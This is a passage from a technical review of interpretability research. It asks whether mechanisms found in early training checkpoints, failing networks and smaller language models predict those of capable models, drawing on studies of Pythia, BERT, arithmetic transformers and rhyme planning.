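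The model was improving overall at this time. Its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Someone tracking only this loss would not have known that the ability was getting worse.

The model gave both names low probabilities, averaging 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one, and on almost 99% of prompts its top prediction was neither name. But accuracy this far below chance means the errors are systematic, so researchers can look for their cause.

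Dahiya and Blondin first replaced the model's internal activity at the second "John" with activity from a prompt that had another name there, such as "Alice". At step 2,000, this raised the average logit difference by 0.95, from −0.75 to +0.20, so the model now favoured the right name on average. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference by 4.12, from +3.79 to −0.33.

Replacing the activity with random values of the same size had almost the same effects, +0.92 early and −4.13 late. The patch's effects therefore came mostly from disrupting the original activity rather than from the name Alice. The effects of random replacements at three other positions in the sentence didn't switch between helpful and harmful.

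The reversal shows that extrapolating from a weak model can be misleading. The finished model needs its information about the second "John" to give the right answer, but someone who had studied only the checkpoint at step 2,000 could reasonably have concluded that the model would do better without it.

### The heads that copy the repeated name

To find what causes the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin tested each of the 144 attention heads in Pythia-160M and selected 21 that seemed to strengthen it. Without changing the selection, they then tested it on new names and sentences, replacing each selected head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated. Averaging keeps the replacement from introducing another name. The logit difference rose by 0.80.

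This shows that the heads contribute to the error but not how. In a second test, the researchers replaced only the information that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with information from the other name. The repeated name's score fell by 2.0 and the other name's score rose by 2.3. The heads were evidently copying whichever name they read.

The effect was much larger than any similar group of heads would produce. In a separate test, replacing the selected group raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing each of 200 comparison groups with similar attention patterns and output sizes changed it by between −0.02 and +0.06. The contrast was less clear in another 160M model, which the researchers used because it has checkpoints every 50 steps. In that model, the selected group raised the logit difference by 0.319 and the best comparison group raised it by 0.316.

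Two simpler explanations turned out to be wrong. One was that the model gives a repeated name an extra boost. In that case, two mentions should raise a name's score by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they raised it by less. The other was that the error came from a direction in the model's activity that encodes whether a name is a repeat. The researchers could read this information from the activity at the second "John", but removing it reduced accuracy further, from 31.7% to as little as 23.0%. The failing model already had some of the information it needed.

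### Giving an early model a mature head

By the end of training, one head in layer 8 of Pythia-160M greatly lowers the score of the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, the final logit difference fell by 2.66, but accuracy stayed at 78% because other components also help.

At step 2,000 of training, this head placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" and had almost no direct effect on that name's score. By step 3,000 it placed 85% of its attention there. Nothing about its behaviour at step 2,000 would have suggested it would soon become so important.

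It wasn't simply doing its later job too quietly either. Multiplying its output by 16 at step 2,000 raised accuracy only to 36%. So the researchers copied the head's final parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged. They did the same in two larger models, taking the checkpoint where each was least accurate:

| Model | Logit difference at its worst checkpoint | After copying in one mature head | End of training | Share of gap closed | Accuracy before and after |
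|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% | 32% → 69% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% | 29% → 89% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% | 36% → 81% |

Copying in the mature parameters of eight randomly chosen heads closed between −5% and 11% of the gap, so copying in mature parameters doesn't help in general. In the 410M model, adding eight mature heads that favour the right name, on top of the suppressing head, closed 88% of the gap.

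The transplanted head took its input from the early model's own activity, so much of the information it needed must already have been there. The early model lacked a component that could use that information. A researcher could have found the information in the early model, but the transplant required a head from the finished model.

### How widely the pattern occurs

The stage of below-chance accuracy is robust in Pythia. Dahiya and Blondin found it in all nine additional 160M training runs they checked, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting parameters. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%. The stage also appeared with new names, new sentence templates and two-token names. On 34 sentences they wrote by hand with more varied wording, the 160M model's accuracy fell to 3%.

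The reversal at the second mention also appeared in much larger Pythia models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, patching there raised the logit difference by 0.43 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 3.96 at the end. In OLMo-1B, an open model from another family, the early benefit was only 0.04 and the later harm was 5.14. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed a similar order of events. Early repetition-sensitive computation was harmful at step 1,500, when the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. The suppressing head was different in each model.

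The detailed account of copying heads applies only to the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. The other experiments used various interventions, so they show that an effect can reverse direction in many models, but not that the same heads or mechanisms are responsible.

Other tasks gave mixed results. On the greater-than task, disrupting the model's information about the starting year improved performance at step 1,000 but hurt it at the end of training in all three main models. The 410M model was already slightly above chance, at 55% accuracy, when the disruption helped it, so a component's role can reverse even if the model never does worse than chance. On a factual task with two competing answers, accuracy fell from 57% to 8% and later recovered to 92%. A head that suppressed the competing answer became important only after the dip.

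The effect did not reverse for subject–verb agreement. Disrupting the activity at a distracting noun between the subject and the verb helped slightly both early in training and at the end, so an experiment on an early checkpoint would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the final model.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The three studies of training are mostly compatible because they cover different stages. In Pythia-160M, the wrong preference is strongest at step 2,000, and the suppressing head becomes active by step 3,000. Tigges and colleagues measured the algorithm's stability only after the circuit had formed, and Nikankin and colleagues started at step 23,000 of a larger model, so neither could have shown that a failing checkpoint and a capable one share a mechanism. It is unknown whether arithmetic also goes through a stage in which some component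 systematically favours wrong answers.

The studies of the names puzzle seem to share a component. Head 6 in layer 4, which Tigges and colleagues identified as a temporary name mover, is also one of the 21 copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin selected at step 2,000. The timing also matches, since 4 billion tokens is about step 1,900. If both papers number the heads the same way, the same head pushed the weak model towards the wrong name and soon afterwards helped the capable model produce the right one.

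This fits with Dahiya and Blondin's finding that the same 21 heads, followed to later checkpoints, eventually became useful as a group. The heuristic of copying a name from earlier in the sentence seems to have remained as one part of a larger mechanism. The early model lacked a way to avoid predicting the repeated name.

Interpreting the model at step 2,000 would therefore have given a partly correct prediction. It would have shown that the model copies names, as the finished model also does, but it would have missed the head that suppresses the repeated name and made the copying heads look like a defect. After the circuit has formed, the main risk is smaller, since a researcher might still identify the right algorithm but the wrong heads.

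The warning about early circuits applies to measurements of faithfulness. Dahiya and Blondin avoided the problem by measuring how far each intervention moved the logit difference. This measurement was informative because the early model consistently made the same error.

### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin also trained small models from scratch to see what kind of data produces a temporary failure. In one task, the input was three symbols. The answer was usually the last symbol, but it was the middle one if the first and last were the same. The usual rule covered 90% to 98% of the examples. In all ten training runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance at some point. In nine of them, changing the repeated symbol at first helped and later did harm.

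A common rule with rarer exceptions is therefore enough to produce both the dip and the reversal. This doesn't show that the Pythia models fail for the same reason, since the small models learned only to repeat a symbol and the researchers didn't examine the mechanism.

Another experiment mixed examples of the names puzzle into ordinary text. When these made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped slightly below chance and then rose to about 90%. At 30% there was no dip, but accuracy on unfamiliar names reached only 76%, even though the model solved every puzzle with familiar names. A model whose accuracy never dips can therefore learn a less general solution.

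Two models trained only on ordinary web text developed the harmful sensitivity to repetition but never became good at the puzzle. Ordinary text can evidently produce the early error, but these runs don't show what leads to the recovery.

It remains unclear why copying develops before suppression in Pythia. Lowering a name's score may be useful only once something else has raised it, or the order may depend on how often each operation helps predict the training text. Dahiya and Blondin point out that distinguishing these explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

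## Experiments that alter training to test an early or failed mechanism

Checkpoints show the order in which mechanisms develop, but one mechanism can come before another without contributing to it. Researchers have to alter training to find out whether a later ability needs an earlier mechanism. They can block the early mechanism and see whether the ability still develops, or induce it and see whether the ability improves.

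### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra argues in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that a structure in a finished model may be there only because of the model's history. It could be a side effect that never had a function, a leftover like the human tailbone, or a precondition for something that developed later. Saphra suggests repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints, and adds that claims about causes require interventions.

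Ablating parts of a finished model can give misleading results. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra points out that switching off a neuron may do damage simply because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen with a mechanism left over from earlier in training. If other components have learned to cancel the mechanism's output, they keep doing so after it is removed, and accuracy falls. The model might have done just as well if the mechanism had never formed.

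The June 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues extends this argument to AI research in general. They propose judging our understanding of training by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a model's properties from its training set-up, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. They say even these abilities would not be enough to show understanding, because someone could find a working procedure by trial and error without knowing why it works.

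### Neurons that respond to one class

In finished image classifiers, researchers found that they could ablate neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, with little effect on accuracy. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks develop them at all. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on a large collection of labelled photographs and measured each neuron's selectivity as

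$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It soon fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones, which have to separate the classes to give an answer. In most of the early and middle layers, ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the first few epochs than later. But ablating randomly chosen neurons did even more damage at every stage, so these ablations alone give little reason to think selective neurons are special.

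The researchers then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers during training. A strong penalty from the start made the network significantly less accurate throughout training, but the same penalty had almost no effect if it began after the first epoch. Selectivity early in training therefore seems to help the network learn, even though the network can later do without it.

Preventing selective neurons from forming sometimes improved performance in earlier experiments on smaller networks. In ResNet-50, a weak penalty on selectivity made little difference, and a strong one hurt performance if applied from the start of training. These results are more complicated than Saphra's statement in Quanta Magazine that preventing such neurons from forming improves performance.

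A strong penalty on selectivity might also disrupt the first epoch for reasons other than reduced selectivity. Strongly encouraging selectivity early in training was harmful too, and both changes made the network predict some classes too often for a few epochs. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered over 20 or more epochs, so early selectivity may not be essential.

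They suspect that selective neurons begin as a crude shortcut. The network is close to linear at first, so its later layers can pass on class signals from earlier ones. As evidence, they found that activity in early and late layers was unusually similar during the first few epochs. If they are right, interpreting a checkpoint from this period would reveal a shortcut that the network was using at the time, but that mattered much less to the finished network.

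### Attention to grammatical neighbours

Chen and colleagues tested a structure that seems to have a more lasting role. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, if the missing word is "nests", one head might attend to "builds" and another to "ugly".

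They measured the structure by how often attention picked out a word's correct grammatical partner. They measured grammatical ability by whether the model assigned a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a pair than to the unacceptable one. In normal training, the structure appeared abruptly and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards, both during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. But across runs with different random seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with the models' abilities.

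To test whether the structure matters, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on missing words, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

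| Treatment of the structure | Loss on missing words | Grammar accuracy | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training also removed the sudden jump in grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that complex grammatical abilities require the structure, though they acknowledge that the model eventually represents some of them in other ways. The model's 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty also discourages attention to some of the most informative words in a sentence, which could by itself hurt performance.

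Briefly suppressing the structure slightly improved the loss, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers attribute the improvement to competition between strategies. When they suppressed the structure throughout training, the loss dropped suddenly around step 6,000, long before the structure would normally appear. The model had apparently found another strategy, perhaps one that uses all the words in a passage, largely regardless of how close they are to the missing word.

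The effect of lifting the penalty depended on whether this alternative had developed. Lifting it well before step 6,000 made the grammatical structure form sooner and more strongly than usual, while lifting it well after that step prevented the structure's sudden rise. Lifting it while the alternative was developing produced the worst models. How a weak model develops can therefore depend on which strategy it already uses, as well as on what it lacks.

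### Blocking and forcing copying

Induction heads, which help models continue repeated sequences, also form suddenly. They appear at about the same time as language models get better at in-context learning, or learning a task from examples in the prompt. Some researchers therefore suspected that many kinds of in-context learning depend on them.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded every token an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. At step 5,000, this model continued a repeated random sequence 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normally trained model. A third model, whose loss excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens, also scored 94%, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the difference.

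Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks that mostly require a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. By the end of training, the model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. In some tasks, though, the right answer happened to appear among the examples. When they prevented this, the model with suppressed copying scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%, and both acquired the ability at about the same time. The normal model had evidently got some of its answers by copying.

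This is good evidence that these abilities don't need the usual burst of induction heads. A weaker form of copying survived, though, so the abilities may still depend on some copying. The main comparison also uses only one training run per method, although a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short random sequences, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text of models with 130 million to one billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text had more strong induction heads than the one trained on the mixture. The added sequences did not consistently improve in-context learning.

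Adding copied sequences to the training data also seemed to make the models less dependent on their induction heads. Ablating the strongest induction heads lowered the in-context learning score by 19.5% in the largest natural-text model and by 14.5% in the one trained with copied sequences. These measurements are noisy, since ablating random heads in the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%. The added sequences also replaced some natural text. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a mechanism's importance by how prominent it looks. A researcher could recognise a weak model's mechanism in a capable one and overestimate how much the capable model relies on it.

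### A replacement that reuses earlier parts

An early strategy can disappear while some of its parts stay in use. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports this in two-layer transformers that label handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two labeled characters, then a third to label. One of the two examples always belongs to the same class as the third, but it is usually a different handwritten version. Each class keeps the same label throughout training.

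A network can solve this by finding the matching character in the prompt and copying its label, which is in-context learning. It can also memorise which label belongs to which character, then look for that label in the prompt and copy it. The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to tell which strategy a network used. Early in training, the networks mostly gave the character's new label, but by the end they gave the one they had memorised.

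Both strategies use the same second-layer heads to copy a label, but the first layer changes during training. Early on, it links each label to the character before it, so the second layer can choose the label after the matching character. Later, each label position attends mainly to itself, and the preceding character no longer matters. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved much as before, except at the very start of training.

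Singh and colleagues then trained networks on data that only in-context learning could solve, because the labels kept changing. Networks that started from scratch got stuck for a long time, but those given a fixed second layer from a network that had ended up using memorised labels learned quickly. Second layers from networks that had never used in-context learning also worked, but only if they came from a middle stage of training. Once a network had fully developed the memorising strategy, in-context learning no longer appeared, so the two strategies also compete.

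The researchers summarise this in a small mathematical model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (E_1+\mu)E_2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

$$E_1=\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2,\qquad E_2=\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2$$

$E_1$ is the error of in-context learning and $E_2$ is the error of the memorising strategy. The lists of numbers $b$ and $c$ represent the parts the two strategies share, while $a$ and $d$ represent their separate versions of the first layer. Stars mark the ideal values, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. Learning $b$ and $c$ helps both strategies, but the term with $\alpha$ penalises a network for having both $a$ and $d$.

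In the simulation, $d$ is eight times as long as $a$ and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning develops first. But if $\mu$ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of $\mu E_2$, so the network keeps learning $d$, and $a$ eventually shrinks back to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning removes the whole error and should persist.

Singh and colleagues made in-context learning as accurate as memorising by putting the exact image from the question into the prompt, and in-context learning then lasted. Someone who interpreted an early checkpoint could therefore correctly describe how it copies labels, but whether the network keeps choosing labels that way depends on a detail of the training data.

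### What a failing multiplication network lacks

Some networks never become capable, however long they train. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared one of these with a successful network of the same two-layer design on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The failing network was trained only on problems and answers, and got fewer than 1% of the answers completely right. A 12-layer network did no better. The successful network was also trained on the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed from its training data, and it reached 100%.

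Multiplication requires the network to combine digits that are far apart. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call the digits of the two inputs $a_i$ and $b_j$. The running total for answer digit $k$ is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous position. The answer digit is the last digit of $\hat{c}_k$, and the rest is the next carry. In 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

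In four-digit multiplication, the middle digits of the answer depend on the most digit products. The failing network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. When Bai and colleagues changed single digits in the problem, the failing network's middle answer digits did not respond correctly. A linear probe also estimated the running total much more accurately from the successful network's activity than from the failing one's.

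In the successful network, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about their products at various positions in the prompt. Second-layer heads then collect the information used to compute each answer digit.

The researchers then repaired the training procedure without showing any intermediate steps. They read an estimate $z_k^h$ of the running total from each of two second-layer heads and penalised its error:

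$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h-\hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

A two-layer network trained this way reached 99% accuracy. Its mechanism resembled the successful network's but was not identical, since one of its heads attended to all the relevant digits at once.

A failed model can therefore be informative even if a capable model uses none of its rules. Its errors can show where something is missing, and researchers can test that diagnosis by adding the missing piece, much as they did in Pythia by transplanting a mature attention head. But Bai and colleagues knew how to multiply and had a successful network for comparison, so they knew to look for the running total. On a task with no known method, a researcher might see where a model fails without knowing what it lacks.

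What a model lacks also depends on how the problem is presented to it. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes that multiplication inherently requires combining distant digits. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of up to six binary digits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096.

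However, Wei's grid already contains the products, and the training data included the correct result of every update. The grid and training data therefore supply much of what the failing transformer had to learn, so the two results are compatible. Five other designs, including transformers, learned the individual updates perfectly from the same grid but failed on larger numbers when they had to apply the updates repeatedly. What one weak model lacks may thus be irrelevant to a capable model with a different design and input format.

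### Early arithmetic skills that later ones need

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about ten million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and worked down to the units, the reverse of how people add, even when they had to write the units first. Larger networks and a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Pythia model showed the same pattern. In multiplication by a single digit, networks learned the digits at both ends of the answer first and then worked inward, as did the networks that Bai and colleagues trained.

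Zhao and colleagues attribute the order in which the digits are learned to which patterns are visible in the data. A large first digit in any of the numbers makes a large total more likely, so the network can start learning the thousands digit immediately. The lower digits offer no such clue. For example, knowing that one of two numbers ends in 2 doesn't help predict the last digit of their sum. But if the units column is also known to produce a carry, the other number must end in 8 or 9, so the sum must end in 0 or 1. Learning something about the higher digits, including the carries they receive, can therefore make the lower digits learnable.

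To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the networks' accuracy on the lower digits was still close to chance. The random labels themselves might have disrupted training, so the researchers also tried keeping the correct answers but leaving the thousands digit out of the loss. Accuracy on the three lower digits again stayed close to chance, even though the network output them before the thousands digit.

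These experiments suggest that networks can learn the rest of the task because they first learn to estimate the thousands digit. A researcher who interpreted an early checkpoint could easily miss this and dismiss the estimate as a crude heuristic that a capable network would replace. Zhao and colleagues studied only the networks' answers, so we don't know whether the finished network still uses the same computation.

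Skills that develop side by side can also interfere with each other. A network learning to compare two numbers temporarily got worse at using the thousands digit while it learned when to answer "equal". In networks that sort four numbers, some interference remained at the end of training. Their final error rate on ordinary test problems was 1.7%, but they sometimes swapped digits between similar numbers, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. These errors occurred on 6.6% of problems where the second and last digits of two similar numbers implied opposite orders, and on 3.6% of problems where they implied the same order.

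## Finished models of different strength compared on one task

Most of the comparisons so far have been between versions of one network, such as an early and a late checkpoint. In practice, the capable model is often a separate, larger model, and researchers may be able to interpret only smaller, related models. Comparing finished models tests whether interpreting a smaller model reveals the shortcuts a larger one uses, though size is rarely the only difference between them.

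### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

A language model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some representation of the noun before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and earlier words that fit it.

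They tested five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family on 458 prompts of this kind, 353 of which need "a" and 105 "an". Every model got more than 80% of the "a" prompts right. The "an" prompts separated them:

| Parameters | Answers on "an" prompts | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes right, more often in the larger model | Many more active when the model is right than when it is wrong |
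| 14 billion | More than 80% right | Many active whether it is right or wrong |

Always answering "a" would score 77% on the whole set, so accuracy alone makes the two smallest models look better than they are. These models can probably work out the missing word. In a similar task, models had to write "is" or "are" before the answer to a subtraction, and the weaker ones produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

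Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models using transcoders, auxiliary networks that each imitate one block of neurons with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate other features that raise the probability of "an", the correct article.

The researchers then set the features for the coming noun to zero, which made the models worse at "an" prompts they had got right. Multiplying those features by five made the models, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, much better at "an" prompts they had got wrong. Amplifying random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the noun features seem to work largely through the later features that favour "a" or "an".

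### Why the middling models are more useful

Interpreting the smallest models reveals little because their noun features are seldom active, and multiplying an inactive feature by five has no effect. The usual practice of keeping only the prompts a model gets right hides even more, because it removes every "an" prompt. On the remaining "a" prompts, the noun features hardly matter even in the largest model. A researcher would correctly find a default in favour of "a" but see no sign of what later overrides it.

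A model with 4 or 8 billion parameters succeeds on some "an" prompts and fails on others, so its successes can be compared with its failures. That comparison suggests that the noun features become active more reliably as models get larger. Someone who had studied only the 8-billion-parameter model could have made a good prediction about the 14-billion-parameter one.

They would have needed to know what to look for, though. Hanna and Ameisen took the idea from an earlier analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Lindsey and colleagues had found features for planned words. Hanna and Ameisen's automated search also used the expected noun to decide which features counted. Half-formed features would be much harder to recognise on a task where nobody knows what the capable model represents.

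Even the 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme only about 60% of the time on a harder task, completing a rhyming couplet. It writes most of the second line, detects that the line is about to end, and then retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Replacing that sound with another changed the rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, but the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words did.

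Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a word such as "rabbit" in advance and builds the line towards it. Qwen-3's couplets would have been a poor guide to this planning, though the larger Qwen models show occasional hints of it, such as a feature for "night" that becomes active before the phrase "in the night".

### Rhymes in other model families

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They focused on the line break after the first line, where a model could choose a rhyme before writing the second.

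First they trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's internal activity at each position. They measured planning as the probes' accuracy at the line break minus their accuracy at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3 this gap grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families it was clearly above zero only in the largest model.

To test whether the models use this information, they then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of continuations. It had almost no effect in any other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice Gemma's size. Those models still relied on the rhyme word itself, which agrees with the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen describe in Qwen-3.

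The smaller Gemma models hold rhyme information at the line break but don't use it there. In the largest one, five attention heads account for most of the transfer to that position. The smaller models resemble the early Pythia model in the names puzzle, which already had information that it could not use until another head developed.

Someone using only probes would have predicted that the largest model in each of the three families plans at the line break, and would have been right about one of them. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% figure is imprecise (95% interval: 48% to 78%), but the difference from the other families is large.

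### Addition networks with one layer and with two

Small networks trained to do addition allow a closer comparison, because researchers can change the depth and keep nearly everything else the same. Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer network that made 12,621 mistakes in a million five-digit problems. A two-layer network with the same number of heads and random seed made none, after half as many training steps.

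The shallow network fails on long carries, but Quirke and Barez found that it can handle 45 + 55, where the carry passes through only one column that sums to nine. If the million problems were random, its 1.3% error rate is further evidence that it follows the more complete of the two proposed rules.

The uncertainty about which rule the shallow network follows is fairly small, but it leaves open whether the two-layer networks extend the shallow network's method or replace it. If the shallow network follows the fuller rule, it already makes the three-way distinction (carry, no carry or uncertain) for the neighbouring column, and the two-layer networks extend that distinction to every column and chain the results together. If it follows the simpler rule, the distinction is new in the two-layer networks.

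The extra layer makes the chaining possible. In a one-layer transformer, attention heads can access only the original digits, so no position can use a carry computed at another position. With two layers, the network can start computing carries while still processing the second number, and later positions can use the results.

One of the accurate networks still partly uses the cruder step. For one answer digit, it recalculates the three-way value of the neighbouring column and uses the resolved carry from an earlier position only where the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think this is because the network first learned the cruder value, which gets it to about 90% accuracy, and then learned to use the resolved carry for the remaining cases.

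Kruthoff found that separately trained two-layer networks split the task between their layers in a similar way. The first layer separates column sums below ten from those of ten or more, with nine as a special case, and the second sorts problems by whether the column needs a carry.

Quirke and colleagues also tested reuse directly by copying an accurate addition network into a larger one and training the result on both addition and subtraction. In one such network, 40 of the 48 inherited components helped with subtractions that have a positive answer, and 42 still helped with addition. But accuracy suffered when the researchers kept resetting the inherited parameters to their original values, so the larger network could build on the smaller one's mechanism only if it was free to change it.

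### Adding with long and short waves

Networks of the same size and design can also differ in strength because of what they learned beforehand. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. It reached 99.74% accuracy when training started from the pretrained language model and 94.44% when it started from random parameters.

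The pretrained model scores possible answers with a sum of waves. In an idealised form, the score of a candidate $c$ for the problem $a+b$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_T A_T \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(c-a-b)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of a wave and $A_T$ is its strength. These are the contributions for 15 + 93 if every wave has a strength of 1:

| Candidate | $T=520$ | $T=10$ | $T=5$ | $T=2$ |
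|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 107 | 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 |
| 118 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The long wave has nearly the same value at 107 and 108, and the short waves have the same values at 108 and 118. Together they single out the correct answer, 108. This is compatible with the bag of heuristics in Llama 3 8B.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed this division of labor by filtering out waves. When they removed the long waves from the blocks of neurons, accuracy fell to 36%, but the last digit mostly stayed right. When they removed the short waves from the attention heads, accuracy fell to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than six.

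The model trained from scratch had no prominent short waves. It estimated the size of the answer and was often off by one. Someone interpreting it would have found half of the better model's method and wrongly predicted the better model's mistakes. When language models add without special training, their errors are mostly multiples of ten, including 93% of the errors from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and all of the errors from GPT-4.

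The weaker model lacked a good representation of numbers. GPT-2 Small reached only 54% on the same task when trained from scratch. With the pretrained model's number representations fixed and everything else starting from random values, it reached 100% in all five runs.

However, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergent Evolution* that networks trained from scratch on addition can also develop the short waves. They do so when answers span several tokens, because each token then requires a sum that wraps around at 1,000. When the answer is a single token, whether the waves develop depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. The gap that Zhou and colleagues found therefore partly results from their set-up, and a different from-scratch network might have been a better guide to the capable model.

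Fu and colleagues also show that a model can have such waves without encoding a number's last digit in a way that a linear probe can recover. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same ten billion tokens. The LSTM's number representations had a stronger wave of period ten than the transformer's, but the probe recovered the last digit well from the transformer and only at chance level from the LSTM.

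A weak model can have the same visible pattern as a capable one without having a representation it could calculate with, because a wave requires only that the averages of the groups differ. Suppose a network represents each number by a single value, and the values for even numbers average one unit more than those for odd numbers. That difference produces a wave of length two. But if the values within each group are spread over thousands of units, no cut-off will separate even numbers from odd ones.

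### Which heads drive few-shot learning

Induction heads are a mechanism that researchers first found in two-layer models and then looked for in large ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they play a major role in in-context learning in large models as well as small ones.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate. To find these heads, the researchers used prompts $\tilde p$ in which they had shuffled the example answers, so that the task was unclear. They then replaced a head's output with its average $\bar a$ over proper prompts for the task:

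$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

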